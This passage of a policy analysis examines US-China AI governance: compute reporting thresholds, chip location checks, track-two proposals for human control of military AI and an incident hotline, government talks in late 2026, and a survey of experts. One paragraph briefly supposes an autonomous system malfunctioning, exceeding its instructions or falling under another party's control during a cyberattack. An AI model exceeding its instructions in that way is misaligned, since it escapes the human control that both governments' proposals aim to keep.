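In the newsletter's summary, Cai does not apply her principles to particular compute measures. Her principles would lead to very different judgments of three measures already in American law or before Congress.

| Measure as written | Reciprocity | Bounded scope | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in US state laws | Partly: same duty for every nationality, but American legislators chose it | Mostly: covers only very large training runs | Partly: other countries can copy it but had no say in it |
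| November 2026 rule on data centres abroad | No: depends on whether the customer is Chinese | No: covers much ordinary commercial work | No: host countries apply a rule written in Washington |
| Location checks in the Chip Security Act | No: cover exported chips only | Partly: ask only where a chip is, but ask it of every covered chip | No: host countries have no role in the design |

The reporting threshold needs the fewest changes. China and the United States could negotiate the threshold, require reports from their own developers and exchange summaries. This would fit Cai's call for early warning. Other countries could help choose the threshold without taking on much of a burden, since few of their developers would reach it.

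Choosing the reporting threshold would be difficult. At 10^26 FLOP, American developers might file nearly all the reports, because Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 fall well below it. Both countries would have the same duty to report, but Beijing would learn about American training while Washington would learn very little about China's. A threshold low enough to include those two models would also catch many of the open models that Cai doesn't want governments to treat as a security problem by default.

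A cloud rule that imposed the same reporting duties on customers of every nationality would meet the reciprocity principle, but to meet the bounded scope principle it would also need a much higher threshold than the November rule's. Cai's warning about cloud services is a strong objection to the November rule, but a weak one to requiring reports only on rare, very large runs. It is also awkward as an objection to identity checks in general, because China has its own real-name rules.

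Location checks would need a different purpose. A chip's location does not indicate how dangerous the model it trains is, so a register of every advanced chip is hard to justify under bounded scope. The register would have a clear purpose if it helped to enforce a training cap that both governments had accepted. Third countries that host the chips could run the landmark servers and see the results themselves.

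### Proposals from the Brookings–CISS dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The Straits Times reported that two participants published proposals that borrow from nuclear arms control in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington (*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

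Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the strike.

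Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan, proposed red lines against letting AI decide independently to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems. He also called for protecting energy, finance and healthcare infrastructure. He asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the same words for very different degrees of autonomy. For instance, an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision but may not meaningfully control it.

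Jiang's third proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. With a hotline, the first government could explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The existing military hotline is a discouraging precedent, because Chinese officials did not take American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. In the emergencies the dialogue's experts describe, leaders might have only minutes to respond. Jiang's hotline would therefore need officers with permission to answer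 before the leadership had decided on a response.

Sisson's and Jiang's proposals would bind both countries equally and reveal nothing about either one's chips, which makes them politically easier than a training cap. But they are much harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips or check a training record, but an outsider usually can't tell whether a person or a program started a cyberattack. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

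### The government talks from September to December

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that official talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they seem to have taken about four months to begin. Roytburg (2026) reported on 24 September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue.

At the September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The Chinese foreign ministry put the "next exchange" in November, according to the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The word "next" fits Roytburg's report of an earlier meeting, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as the first. The White House gave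 a similar account but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

The foreign ministry then set conditions much like Cai's. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 28 September that China was willing to continue the exchanges as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also repeated his call for the UN to have the main role. He did not mention chips in the remarks Xinhua quotes.

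On 10 November Bessent described plans to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, keep humans in control and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel agreed in September was working. Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rule on data centres abroad. Guo called American export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

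Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November despite the dispute. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's official account did not mention AI chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Both governments in effect did what Sun had recommended in May.

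The main AI result of the Shenzhen meeting is known only from the American side. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that this covered "any military decisions" made by the technology, and later that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The second version would leave many smaller decisions to machines. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the agreement lacks the shared definition Jiang wanted.

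Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not explain what they would cover, when officials would negotiate them or how they would work, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

By early December it was unclear whether either the dialogue or the incident channel was operating. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a *South China Morning Post* report, adds that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

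Chinese experts largely agree on what the incident channel needs. Sun wants each government to name the departments responsible, decide which incidents require notification and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. His CISS colleague Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for making contact. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, spoke at the Hong Kong forum where Gao Wen opposed a general slowdown. Gong said the two countries should align their definitions of AI accidents. He also called for mandatory incident reporting, which would be a real burden on Chinese developers, while arguing that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI.

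An incident channel could eventually bring compute back into the safety talks. If AI agents attacked a Chinese power company from rented servers in Thailand, Beijing would want to know who had rented the servers, and the cloud provider's customer records could show this. Washington would want the same help after an attack on an American company. Customer checks would then be useful to both governments for a purpose other than keeping chips from China.

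### What Chinese contacts asked for in Shanghai

The requests Chinese experts make in private are less diplomatic than their published agendas. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute heard most often that Washington should remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists, which his contacts saw as an easy and clear sign of good faith. They also wanted access to TSMC's chip factories. Graylin doesn't name the people he spoke to, and he ranks their requests by his own sense of how often and how strongly they made them.

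Several contacts made a safety argument against the chip controls. They argued that a developer short of compute has less of it for testing and is more likely to cut corners, so an American government that cared about safety would supply more. The argument has some merit, because thorough tests of a large model need many runs on expensive chips. But a developer could also use additional chips to train a larger model. If it always used 5 percent of its compute for safety, doubling its supply would double the compute for testing and for everything else. The argument is a stronger case for providing access to compute reserved for evaluations than for lifting the controls.

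Graylin also found much less interest in loss of control than the May agendas suggest. Contacts close to the regulators understood "safety" mainly as security and control of information, and developers generally treated it as compliance with government rules. Diplomats and scholars may therefore be offering cooperation on a problem that developers do not yet take very seriously. The warnings from *Qiushi* and the minister of state security came after the conference and may have changed this.

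The most promising idea Graylin heard was an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN. Several people raised it without prompting. Speakers at one session argued that China and the United States don't need the same laws if they can recognise each other's tests and use common categories for incidents. They cited the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded without trusting each other. But Graylin's contacts also doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. That doubt would matter less for a standard that each country could apply and check for itself than for an American promise of future chip sales.

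### A survey of thirteen experts

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, surveyed two groups before the September summit. The first was seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the second was six people involved in Track II talks or AI safety. They gave each of twelve possible topics for an official dialogue two scores from 1 to 5, one for how likely the talks were to make meaningful progress and one for how much that progress would reduce serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some of the topics from the study by Siddiqui and colleagues.

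Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent (presumably the midpoint of the scale) for feasibility: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The leading topics on feasibility and value combined do not require an agreement on compute. They were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

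The former officials had seen talks fail for many reasons. China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking to benefit their companies, but neither trusted the other to judge the intent behind an intrusion. Kimmel expects similar trouble if an AI agreement depends on intent. A FLOP cap would avoid that problem, since a training run's purpose doesn't affect whether it exceeds the limit.

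The survey is too small to support fine comparisons between topics. If one of the seven officials had rated a topic 4 instead of 2, the topic's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel recruited the officials through his own professional contacts and the other group through contacts and referrals, so neither group is a representative sample. The survey had no separate Chinese panel, so its feasibility ratings largely reflect what former American officials expect China to accept.

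### Whether Beijing would see a compute deal as covert containment

Kimmel discusses Plan A, a proposal for agreements to declare compute and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks China may see such deals as a covert way to contain its rise and would hesitate to offer the transparency that arms control requires. He compares this with nuclear weapons, saying China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. Kimmel is American and cites no Chinese assessment of Plan A to support his inference.

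The closest Chinese statement comes from Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he says the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. Trump had given him good grounds for this view by saying he wanted to sell China only older chips, in the same press conference where he announced joint guardrails. Xin Qiang's September warning about locking in advantages is similar.

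But Cui was describing Trump's policy as a whole, and Xin was speaking about the American debate on pacing. Neither assessed a treaty with equal limits and mutual inspections. Guo's complaint about coercion doesn't address one either, because it concerns export controls, which openly restrict China, whereas Kimmel is talking about an agreement that China would sign.

Others in China evidently don't regard all restraint as a trick. Liu Chong of CICIR wants the two countries to agree on criteria for slowing or halting training. Zhou Bo says they have a responsibility to discuss AI risks and, if possible, develop common rules. Graylin's contacts brought up an IAEA-style standard themselves, although a standard for testing models would reveal less than a declaration of every chip. None of them has offered to open China's chip supply to inspectors.

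Kimmel could test his inference by putting his questions to Chinese participants in the Track II dialogues. They could rate an equal training cap with mutual inspections twice, first assuming that American chip controls remain and then that Washington relaxes them. If the ratings rose sharply in the second case, the controls would be the main obstacle. If they stayed low, the problem would more likely be the inspections or the cap itself, and chip concessions would help little.
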